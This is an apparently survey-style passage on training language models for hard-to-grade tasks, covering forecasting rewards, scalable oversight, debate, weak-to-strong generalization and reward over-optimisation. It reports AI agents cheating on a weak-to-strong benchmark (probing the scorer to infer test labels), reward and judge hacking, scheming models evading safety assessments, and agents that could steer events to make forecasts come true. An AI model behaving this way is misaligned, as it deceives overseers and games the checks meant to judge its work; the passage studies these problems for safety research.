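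Tang and colleagues' results are somewhat more encouraging. Models trained with JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood than models trained by imitation did. However, much of this gain depended on the part of JEPO that imitates the reference answer. The researchers also didn't grade any proofs the models wrote, so the result doesn't show that the models got better at writing proofs.

### Good answers that differ from the reference

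All these methods reward reasoning for predicting one expert's words. If the expert wrote "metal fatigue", a policy that correctly concludes that repeated loading cracked the steel may still give that phrase a low probability, because it would word the answer differently. The problem is worse for essays, where a sound objection to the expert's view makes the expert's text less likely and so may score below a conventional reading of the same evidence.

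A likelihood-based reward can also favor familiar phrasing. Much of a long reference answer consists of standard terms and stock phrases, and reasoning that only establishes the topic makes them more probable. In one of *NOVER*'s failed runs, the policy stopped reasoning and wrote little more than a keyword naming the problem's subject. Other runs produced long, garbled text. The full method avoided both failures, partly by regularly updating the model that calculates perplexity to match the policy.

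The probability reward seems to track correctness fairly well on questions with definite answers. Yu and colleagues had people grade responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions. On the general questions, the probability reward ranked correct responses above wrong ones more often than a rule-based checker (61% of the time) or a trained checking model (69%). This test can't be run on essays unless people can already agree on which ones are good.

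Several reference answers help when good answers fall into a few distinct groups, but the way a developer combines them affects which reasoning is rewarded. Suppose two experts give different, equally defensible causes for the collapse. Their answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.01 after reasoning that argues for one cause, and 0.3 each after vague reasoning. Adding the probabilities gives the definite reasoning a higher reward (0.81 against 0.60), but averaging their logarithms gives the vague reasoning a higher reward (−1.20 against −2.41) and so would teach the policy to hedge.

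Zhou and colleagues tried adding equivalent correct answers to mathematics problems and found a slight improvement. Tang and colleagues point out that listing every equivalent answer is usually impractical, and a few references can't represent all the good essays on a research paper. For such tasks, *NOVER* suggests using criteria instead of a reference. The policy writes a story and then an assessment of it, and the story earns a reward for making an assessment based on a rubric more probable. This raised the story-writing score from 50.8% to 64.4% without any example stories. Human annotators who compared 100 samples also preferred the new stories on every criterion.

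### Predicting a story's next chapter

Published novels can serve as long reference texts, so no one has to write them for training. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to plan the next chapter of a book. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) lists the model's inputs: a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the plot so far, character sheets, the previous chapter and a brief synopsis of the next one.

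The policy writes a plan, and a separate story-writing model calculates the perplexity of the real next chapter with and without the plan. The reward depends on how much the plan lowers the perplexity. For example, a drop from 12 to 11.4 is a 5% improvement. The story-writing model stays fixed, so the policy can't earn this reward by changing it.

Gurung and Lapata used recently published books, which reduces the risk that the models had already been trained on the chapters. They trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and expert judges strongly preferred the resulting chapters to those from the baselines. The judges' preference is better evidence than a lower perplexity, because a plan could help predict the author's choices without leading to a better chapter. It also shows that a single reference can be useful even when a story could have continued in many other ways. The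 synopsis probably helps, because it gives the policy the direction the author chose.

### Forecasts and honest probabilities

The answer to a forecasting question is unknown when the model sees the question, but later events settle it. The usual reward is based on the Brier score, the same squared error that calibration rewards use for questions with known answers. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the error is (p − y)². A forecast of 80% has an error of 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't.

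As with calibration rewards, the model does best by reporting its real uncertainty. If the event's true probability is q, the average error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.8, the average score is 0.16 for a forecast of 80%, and 0.20 for either 60% or 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest forecast gets the best average score.

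Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, an honest forecast of 80% would receive an average penalty of 0.32, while a forecast of 100% would receive only 0.20. Training on that score would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on 100,000 past yes-or-no questions, 10,000 real and the rest synthetic. The models also received news articles published before the forecast date. On recent questions, averaging the forecasts of seven trained models gave an error of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. This beat much larger leading models of the time. Simulated bets based on the forecasts earned $52, a 10% return, on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on future events.

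### Keeping the answer out of the question

A model can score well on past events by remembering them. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that settled questions may appear in a model's original training text. A model that can search the web may also find reports of what happened.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) shows how much work it takes to prevent this. It trains an agent to search for evidence and forecast the outcome of Polymarket questions. Every question's forecast date and outcome came after the underlying model's release, so the model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. The researchers filtered later information out of the search results. They also hid the market's prices during training, since the agent could otherwise have copied them. All the test questions were settled after the last training question.

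These controls, along with filters for active trading and real uncertainty, left 2,113 questions for training and 265 for testing. That is far fewer than the 100,000 in the earlier experiment, and a developer who adopts a newer model needs an entirely new set.

Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes the risk of leaked answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) has an agent forecast open questions and updates the agent once the answers are known. The researchers trained the agent for eight consecutive days, tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, and report that the forecasts improved.

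### Predicting experiments

Experiments can settle some disputes about research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gives a model two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asks which works better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took the ideas and results from conference papers, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it consult earlier papers.

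Leaks are a particular danger here because the model may have read the papers, and because a description written after the experiment may make the winning idea sound more developed. The researchers therefore also tested their system on new, unpublished projects, whose results the model could not have memorized.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses public leaderboards for language-processing tasks to determine which research ideas performed better. Small models trained on these comparisons matched or beat leading general-purpose models at predicting the results. The researchers suggest using such predictors as reward models for AI agents that propose experiments, though they haven't yet measured how well the predictors would help choose ideas. The leaderboards may also contain errors, and a higher benchmark score is only part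 of what makes an idea valuable.

### Delay, rare events and luck

Forecast questions tend to be about events that are settled soon. In *Do Your Own Research*, the forecast date was 7 to 90 days before the outcome, while it may take years to tell whether a research agenda was worthwhile. A developer can use an earlier sign of success, but it may be misleading. For example, users' immediate approval was a misleading sign for the GPT-4o update that flattered them.

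Rare events provide little information. If an event has a 1% chance, an honest forecast has an average squared error of 0.0099, and a forecast that rules the event out has an average squared error of 0.01. These scores are almost the same, although the difference between the forecasts could matter a great deal if the event is a disaster. A developer would need 69 such independent questions for an even chance of seeing at least one such event.

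Luck also affects scores on ordinary questions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of occurring, and two forecasters give it 80% and 95%. The overconfident forecaster has the lower squared error if the event occurs (0.0025 against 0.04) and the higher one if it doesn't (0.90 against 0.64). The overconfident forecaster's error is higher on average, but it takes roughly 80 independent questions like this before the forecaster who gives the true probability has a 95% chance of being ahead.

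GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group containing only these two forecasts, the one with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference in error. The 95% forecast then gets +1 four times out of five and averages +0.6, so training favours overconfidence even though the scoring rule is proper. The same happens in larger groups if the forecasts are close together. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem.

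Xu et al. add that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely justifies what happened. They also discuss rewards based on market prices, which are less noisy than outcomes but carry over the market's mistakes.

### Predicting well and choosing well

A good forecaster doesn't necessarily give good advice. In the simulated bets, better forecasts led directly to better decisions, because a small bet doesn't affect the event. Most advice is meant to change what happens, so the adviser has to know what would follow from each option, including the ones nobody takes.

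Past outcomes can mislead a model about what causes good results. Suppose a hospital gives an intensive treatment mainly to its sickest patients. A model could correctly predict that patients who receive it are more likely to die, but withholding it might kill more of them. A model trained on published experiments may also learn that ideas tested with large budgets tend to outperform others. This would help it predict results, but adding a large budget to a poor proposal wouldn't make the idea better.

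Using a predictor as a reward risks over-optimisation. The predictor learned from ideas that researchers considered worth testing, and training a policy against it rewards ideas that score higher than any of those. Some may be real improvements, but others may score well only because of the predictor's errors. Running a sample of the proposed experiments would help tell them apart, but only for ideas that are safe to test and produce results soon enough.

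An agent can also make its forecasts more accurate by influencing events. If it predicts that a project will fail and then advises the company to cut the project's funding, it may earn a high reward for accuracy. Using only questions about events the agent can't influence removes this incentive, but leaves out most of the decisions people want advice on.

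## Training when human judgement is systematically wrong

Some tasks have no later outcome to check against and no trustworthy reference answer, and the experts who could grade them tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval fails on these tasks, because approval doesn't indicate correctness and the errors that survive training are the ones reviewers miss. A developer could instead train the model on related tasks that people judge well, and rely on the skill to transfer. The alternative is scalable oversight, which helps people judge the hard task itself.

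The main example is a safety assessment that a company might make before releasing a new AI system. The company would estimate the probability that the system is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can safely test this estimate by releasing the system, so it has to be right the first time.

### Many studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment would combine many pieces of research, and it could be badly wrong even if each piece were sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next system isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, such as the idea that further training selects one of the many characters a model learned from the text it was first trained on. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers lose their value.

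Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of scheming before anyone tests it. Ten papers each report a test that a safe system passes 90% of the time and a scheming one passes 30% of the time, if the theory behind the test is right. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming system passes as often as a safe one. The system passes all ten tests. A reviewer who treats each paper as having an independent 10% chance of relying on a wrong theory would put the probability of scheming at about 1 in 9,500. Because all ten papers rely on the same theory, the correct probability is 1 in 11, and a hundred more such papers would barely change it.

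AI agents may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of one model have the same parameters and training data. The people who review their work may also share biases. Some connections are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the assessment would then depend on which papers it chose.

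AI agents may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent stores a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it, a mistake a human researcher probably wouldn't make.

### Training on an easier task

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between the true task, which a developer wants the model to perform, and the training proxy, a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The developer can run those tests to check the model's predictions.

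Skill at predicting the results of existing tests might carry over to designing experiments, since a model that predicts well may have learned what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly. But it may have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests all miss lies that models tell only when they expect nobody to check, a model could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss the same lies. The developer would struggle to notice, because measuring how well the skill carried over requires a way to grade the experiments.

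A developer therefore needs either better judgement of the true task or a theory that predicts when skills carry over. Carlsmith describes the second approach as process-focused evaluation. People study the AI system that produced a piece of research, including how its behaviour changes between tasks they can grade well and tasks they can't, instead of judging the research directly. He thinks this could work very well if the system isn't scheming. A scheming system might behave well only on the tasks people can grade.

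Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying different training proxies on research problems that people solved after the model's training data cutoff. Because the solutions are known, the developer can see which proxy helped most, though the best proxy for solved problems may not be the best for unsolved ones.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions as a simpler proxy for tasks such as creative writing. Each question presents a pair of responses, and a program checks whether the model chose the one judged better. The program makes this comparison without error, but if that judgement is wrong, it marks the wrong choice as correct.

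### Whether verifiable training spreads to fuzzy tasks

Some people expect models to learn fuzzy skills from enough training on verifiable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly verifiable tasks will also improve performance on others. They attribute models' success at writing to reliable human feedback rather than to generalisation from verifiable tasks, so this success gives no reason to expect the same where human feedback is unreliable.

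One experiment helps separate the two explanations. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. HumanEval tests programming, and the last two columns measure chat.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
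|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, model that checks answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone made the model much better at answering general requests. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since the starting model had only learned to continue text. The benefit seems to level off. An earlier model, trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on mathematics.

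Training on chat requests with a reward model worked much better for chat than training on mathematics with an answer key, and nearly as well for mathematics. It produced longer answers, but it still scored higher on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting (77.0% against 62.8%). These results fit the claim that models do well on everyday fuzzy tasks mainly because developers have usable feedback on those tasks. The models were small, and another language model judged the chat answers.

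The experiment doesn't include a task on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Skills carried over in both directions, so training on verifiable tasks might help somewhat with such a task. But Yin and colleagues could measure the remaining shortfall in chat because they had a reasonable judge. For a safety assessment, nobody would know how large the shortfall was.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

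A developer might also train a capable model on flawed labels and hope that it learns what the labels were meant to convey, instead of copying the mistakes. Researchers study this by having a small model supervise a larger one, so that the small model plays the part of a human supervising an AI system with superhuman abilities. In Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the procedure has three steps:

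1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best performance one could hope for (the ceiling).

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

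If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels did not lower its score. On a task with two possible answers, a student could reach 72% by matching 90% of the supervisor's correct labels and differing from 45% of the wrong ones, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72.

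A student can answer correctly where its supervisor's labels are wrong because it learned a great deal from its original training text. The labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account along these lines, in which the student learns the feature that matters for the task and keeps knowledge that the supervisor lacks. The risk is that the student learns to predict the supervisor instead. With unlimited examples and no other pressure, a student trained to match the labels would also match the mistakes, and its PGR would be zero.

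Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, also helped.

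They had much less success training reward models on comparisons of ChatGPT's responses, the fuzziest task in the study. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the examples once, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes that the student must not train for too long, and that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated.

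Leike, who worked on the experiments, took the reward-model result as some evidence that ordinary training on human feedback won't scale to superhuman models. But he called this reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small language models. The differences could make the real problem harder. Burns and colleagues point out that advanced models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than those of a small model. Their student models' original training data also included plenty of human-level work, while a future model's data won't include examples of superhuman work.

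### Automated researchers try the problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to AI agents. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents' work took five days, cost about $18,000 and reached 0.97.

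One of their methods, which reached 0.78, uses the student's own knowledge to correct flawed labels. The untrained student is prompted to judge which response is better, using several wordings of the question and showing the responses in both orders. The method then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of example, and combines the two sources using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A an 80% probability of being better, while a supervisor that is right 60% of the time labels B as better. The combined probability for A is 73%, so the corrected label favours A. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its new predictions help to correct them again.

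The PGR of 0.97 probably overstates the progress, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so partly tuned their methods to the test questions. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's summary *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

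Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the method above on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training system and data. The score rose by half a point, which could be chance. Sonnet's starting model had only weak preferences between the responses, so it could do little to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for its preferences too simply, by having it choose A or B without reasoning first.

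The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents inferred the correct labels for individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers found and disqualified these entries.

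Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, so researchers can't calculate it for tasks where people can't recognise them. Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many verifiable tasks could train models to judge fuzzier ones, such as how to scope a research project. So far, one method has failed on code and another on Sonnet 4, which gives reason to doubt that a method that works on some tasks will work on others.

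### Splitting a task into parts

Scalable oversight is meant to improve the labels themselves. In the simplest version, a model splits a hard question into easier ones, people answer those, and the developer combines their answers into a reward. Someone who can't tell whether a medical study is convincing may be able to check whether the patient groups were similar, whether the researchers measured the same outcome in both, and whether the arithmetic is right.

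Splitting a task works less well if some of the parts still need difficult judgement. In the medical example, somebody must also decide whether the result applies to patients unlike those in the study. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example from safety assessments, where researchers often experiment on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to decide how much such an experiment reveals about the next real system. Existing proposals assume that one person can answer each part correctly, but experts may disagree about this question or share a mistaken view. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often that is true of alignment research.

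Combining the answers is also difficult. In a logical argument, the conclusion follows if every step is right, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that may depend on one another in complicated ways. In the example of the ten papers, a person could assess each paper perfectly and still understate the risk more than 800-fold by treating the papers as independent. Researchers who assess the safety of engineered systems sometimes map these dependencies in a network diagram, but they can include only the ones they know about.

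Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its success would determine the first agent's reward. People would then have much less to read and combine. But if all the original papers made the same false assumption, the first agent could earn a high reward by repeating it in the new studies.

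### Critiques written by models

A model can also help a grader by pointing out flaws. A bug in a long program may be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. In a 2024 talk, Leike described how OpenAI trained a model to write such critiques. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding requests and recorded them. OpenAI then had the model review the altered answers and rewarded it for helpful critiques that identified flaws.

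The trained critic missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike estimated that a larger model would have needed about 30 times as much computing in the first stage of training to achieve the same improvement. But the bugs in this test resembled those in the critic's training. In a harder test, people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

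In another experiment from the same period, OpenAI researchers trained three models together to get solutions that are easy to check. An honest model learned to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems that a small verifier model would accept as right. A separate, "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, while the verifier learned to tell the difference. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at telling whether it was right. When the researchers trained only the honest model and rewarded it just for correct answers, people's accuracy fell. However, training for easily checked solutions left the honest model solving fewer problems than it could have.

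Both experiments relied on known flaws or correct answers during training. More recent evidence is also modest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four methods by hand in 2026, one of which trained the stronger model to write critiques for the weaker one. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on chatbot preferences. Carlsmith doubts that help of this kind would let typical crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory.

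### Debate

In a debate, a second model has a reason to expose the flaws in the first one's argument. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. A judge receives a question with two possible answers, which they can't easily decide between alone.
2. Two models each argue for a different answer.
3. Each model reads the other's argument and attacks its weakest point, often over several rounds.
4. The judge chooses an answer, and in training the winning model earns the reward.

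Debate relies on the hope that any argument for a false claim contains at least one false step, which the opposing model can point out to the judge. The judge then has to check only that step instead of the whole argument. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which both human and model judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

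*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) also recorded judges' prior beliefs, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate judges started lower, so they had more room to improve, and they still got more than four in ten questions wrong. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was also too uncertain to count as evidence.

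Judges who were very confident after a debate were right more often than the rest, so a developer might choose to train only on their verdicts. Replacing human judges with weaker language models would be cheaper, but debate made some of these models significantly more accurate and others less accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about model judges. It reports that debate gives a weaker judge a better reward label for a stronger model's answer than consultancy or reading the answer alone. In its debates, unlike those in the other paper, the second model criticises the answer and doesn't have to defend an answer it believes to be false. The paper also cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given skill gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but every method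 succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

Mathematical guarantees for debate usually assume that people answer the final, simple questions correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces this assumption with limits on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. Suppose these limits are 20% and 10%. A false claim then passes one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks less than 3% of the time. But further checks don't reduce the 10% if the person makes the same mistake in every check. Debate therefore helps most when the judge can recognise a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. If judges share a misconception, a model may win by appealing to it.

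### Whether automated research can go ahead anyway

In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. He suggested that its techniques might not help because the fuzzy tasks for which it has labels may not benefit from reasoning. For example, thinking for longer or reading a debate may not make anyone better at telling which of two jokes is funnier. If he is right, the disappointing results are weak evidence of how well these techniques would work on research questions, where reasoning matters more but reliable labels are scarce.

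Leike argues that AI systems can automate much of alignment research even without a solution to this problem. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example by using performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong training and automated audits for the behaviour of released models. In other areas, they could write a rubric, train against it and revise it whenever a model exploits it. He also thinks researchers only need a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could understand its work because it is in their own field, and the system could then work on aligning a superintelligence.

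Leike concedes that models may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Developers could compensate by letting models try many ideas and then repeat the most interesting experiments several times. He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small part of his team's research time. But a quick decision can still determine whether a safety assessment is right. Repeating an experiment also reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares.

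Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute, who later co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, raised three objections in the comments on Leike's post. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Research by copies of one model would lose much of this protection. Developers also can't isolate the fuzzy judgements to check them, because even routine coding involves choices about what to plot and which patterns to report. Finally, he expects these judgements to get worse. Models learn to explain their work partly from human examples, and as they go beyond what people have done, they will depend more on people's preferences between outputs.

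Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, which would let them notice such errors and adjust the models' instructions. He thought most of the small judgements matter little, but called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. On the last objection, he replied that human-level research needs little generalisation beyond human ability, because developers can collect examples from alignment researchers. Pfau answered that he was more worried about models whose research taste is too good for people to follow. Developers would have to let these models steer the research without understanding their choices, or give up much of the models' productivity.

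Leike's first reply depends on reviewers noticing an error that many outputs share. The experiment with nine Claude agents gives him some support, because the researchers caught the cheating. But they hadn't foreseen it, and they had correct answers to test the agents' methods against. A reviewer deciding what a set of experiments implies about a future system has no such answers. Another commenter on Leike's post doubted that PGR captures the hard part of the problem at all.

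The evidence is stronger for the part of Leike's case that concerns measurable problems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten alignment failures, each measured by a benchmark, without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers, who had up to eight hours, closed 20%.

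Carlsmith proposes that AI systems first automate alignment research that experiments can test, including large studies of which oversight methods work and how skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. The results could then help people evaluate conceptual research, which they now judge mainly by thinking about it. He counts philosophy and predictions about the distant future as conceptual research, and thinks people have been much worse at reaching agreement on such questions than on questions in the experimental sciences.

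## Telling real improvement from a higher score

A training run almost always ends with a higher reward than it started with, because the updates push the reward up. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model four times, and each time the training grader's score was highest at or near the end. In two of the runs, a panel of stronger judges gave its highest scores to outputs from around the middle of training. Deciding whether a run worked therefore requires evidence that was not used in training.

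### The over-optimisation curve

By 2022 researchers knew that training too hard against a reward model could make outputs worse, but measuring the effect took a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced those judgements with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a policy against one small model at a time. During training, they also scored the policy's outputs with the gold model, but they did not use those scores to train the policy.

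The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. A simple curve fits the gold score for each of the two ways of optimising that they tried:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score measured relative to the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of KL( π ‖ π₀ ), the divergence of the optimised policy π from the starting policy π₀. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model and the method. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it fall earlier and more steeply. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, but draws n outputs and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. The resulting divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

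For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. By the formula, a policy that was at its best after 1,000 steps would be back at its starting quality after about 2,700.

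Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer. Larger policies didn't over-optimise noticeably sooner. Penalising divergence from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second curve also fits methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length during training with these methods didn't prevent over-optimisation.

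The curves show only how a small reward model diverges from a larger one. Gao and colleagues note that the gold labels could also differ from what people want, and that their experiment can't measure this.

### Recent results for judge models and rubrics

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a similar design for creative writing. Its reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, learned from Reddit users' votes on stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate it, then used those judges to train policies. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

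With one reasoning judge, the policy's Elo rating from the reference judge reached 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the reference judge would prefer the peak version to the final one about 85% of the time. Accuracy on a fixed test was again a poor guide to usefulness in training. The conclusion that judges should skip the reasoning is less certain, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The reference judge, like the judges that did better, answered without reasoning first, so it may share some of their tendencies. A limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

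Rubrics don't prevent over-optimisation either. Mahmoud and colleagues compared training with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of three judges unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The policy trained with the weaker grader scored highest on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

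Even with the stronger grader, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline on physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. It attributes much of the decline to weighted sums, which let easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that the quality of rubric-trained policies rises and then falls on kinds of task that training didn't cover.

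Some of these faults are hard to spot by reading. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that gave high marks for a criterion even when the answer left out the required information entirely. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies easily learned to exploit judge models on school mathematics. The answers that the judges wrongly accepted were ordinary wrong solutions, which a developer looking only for garbled or formulaic text would have missed.

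### Holding back an evaluator

The easiest check is to score the outputs with an evaluator that had no part in training, preferably a model from another family with a different prompt and no access to the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this with two judges. In one comparison, the average score from one judge rose from 0.637 to 0.648, a small gain but one measured independently of the training grader.

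An evaluator stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 saved versions of a model are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score almost 4 points above its true level. The developer can use one evaluator to choose a version, but should then test that version on new prompts with a different evaluator.

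If a panel of strong judges is too expensive, the policy's probabilities may show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Since the measure covers only the rubric's criteria, it can't assess qualities the rubric omits.

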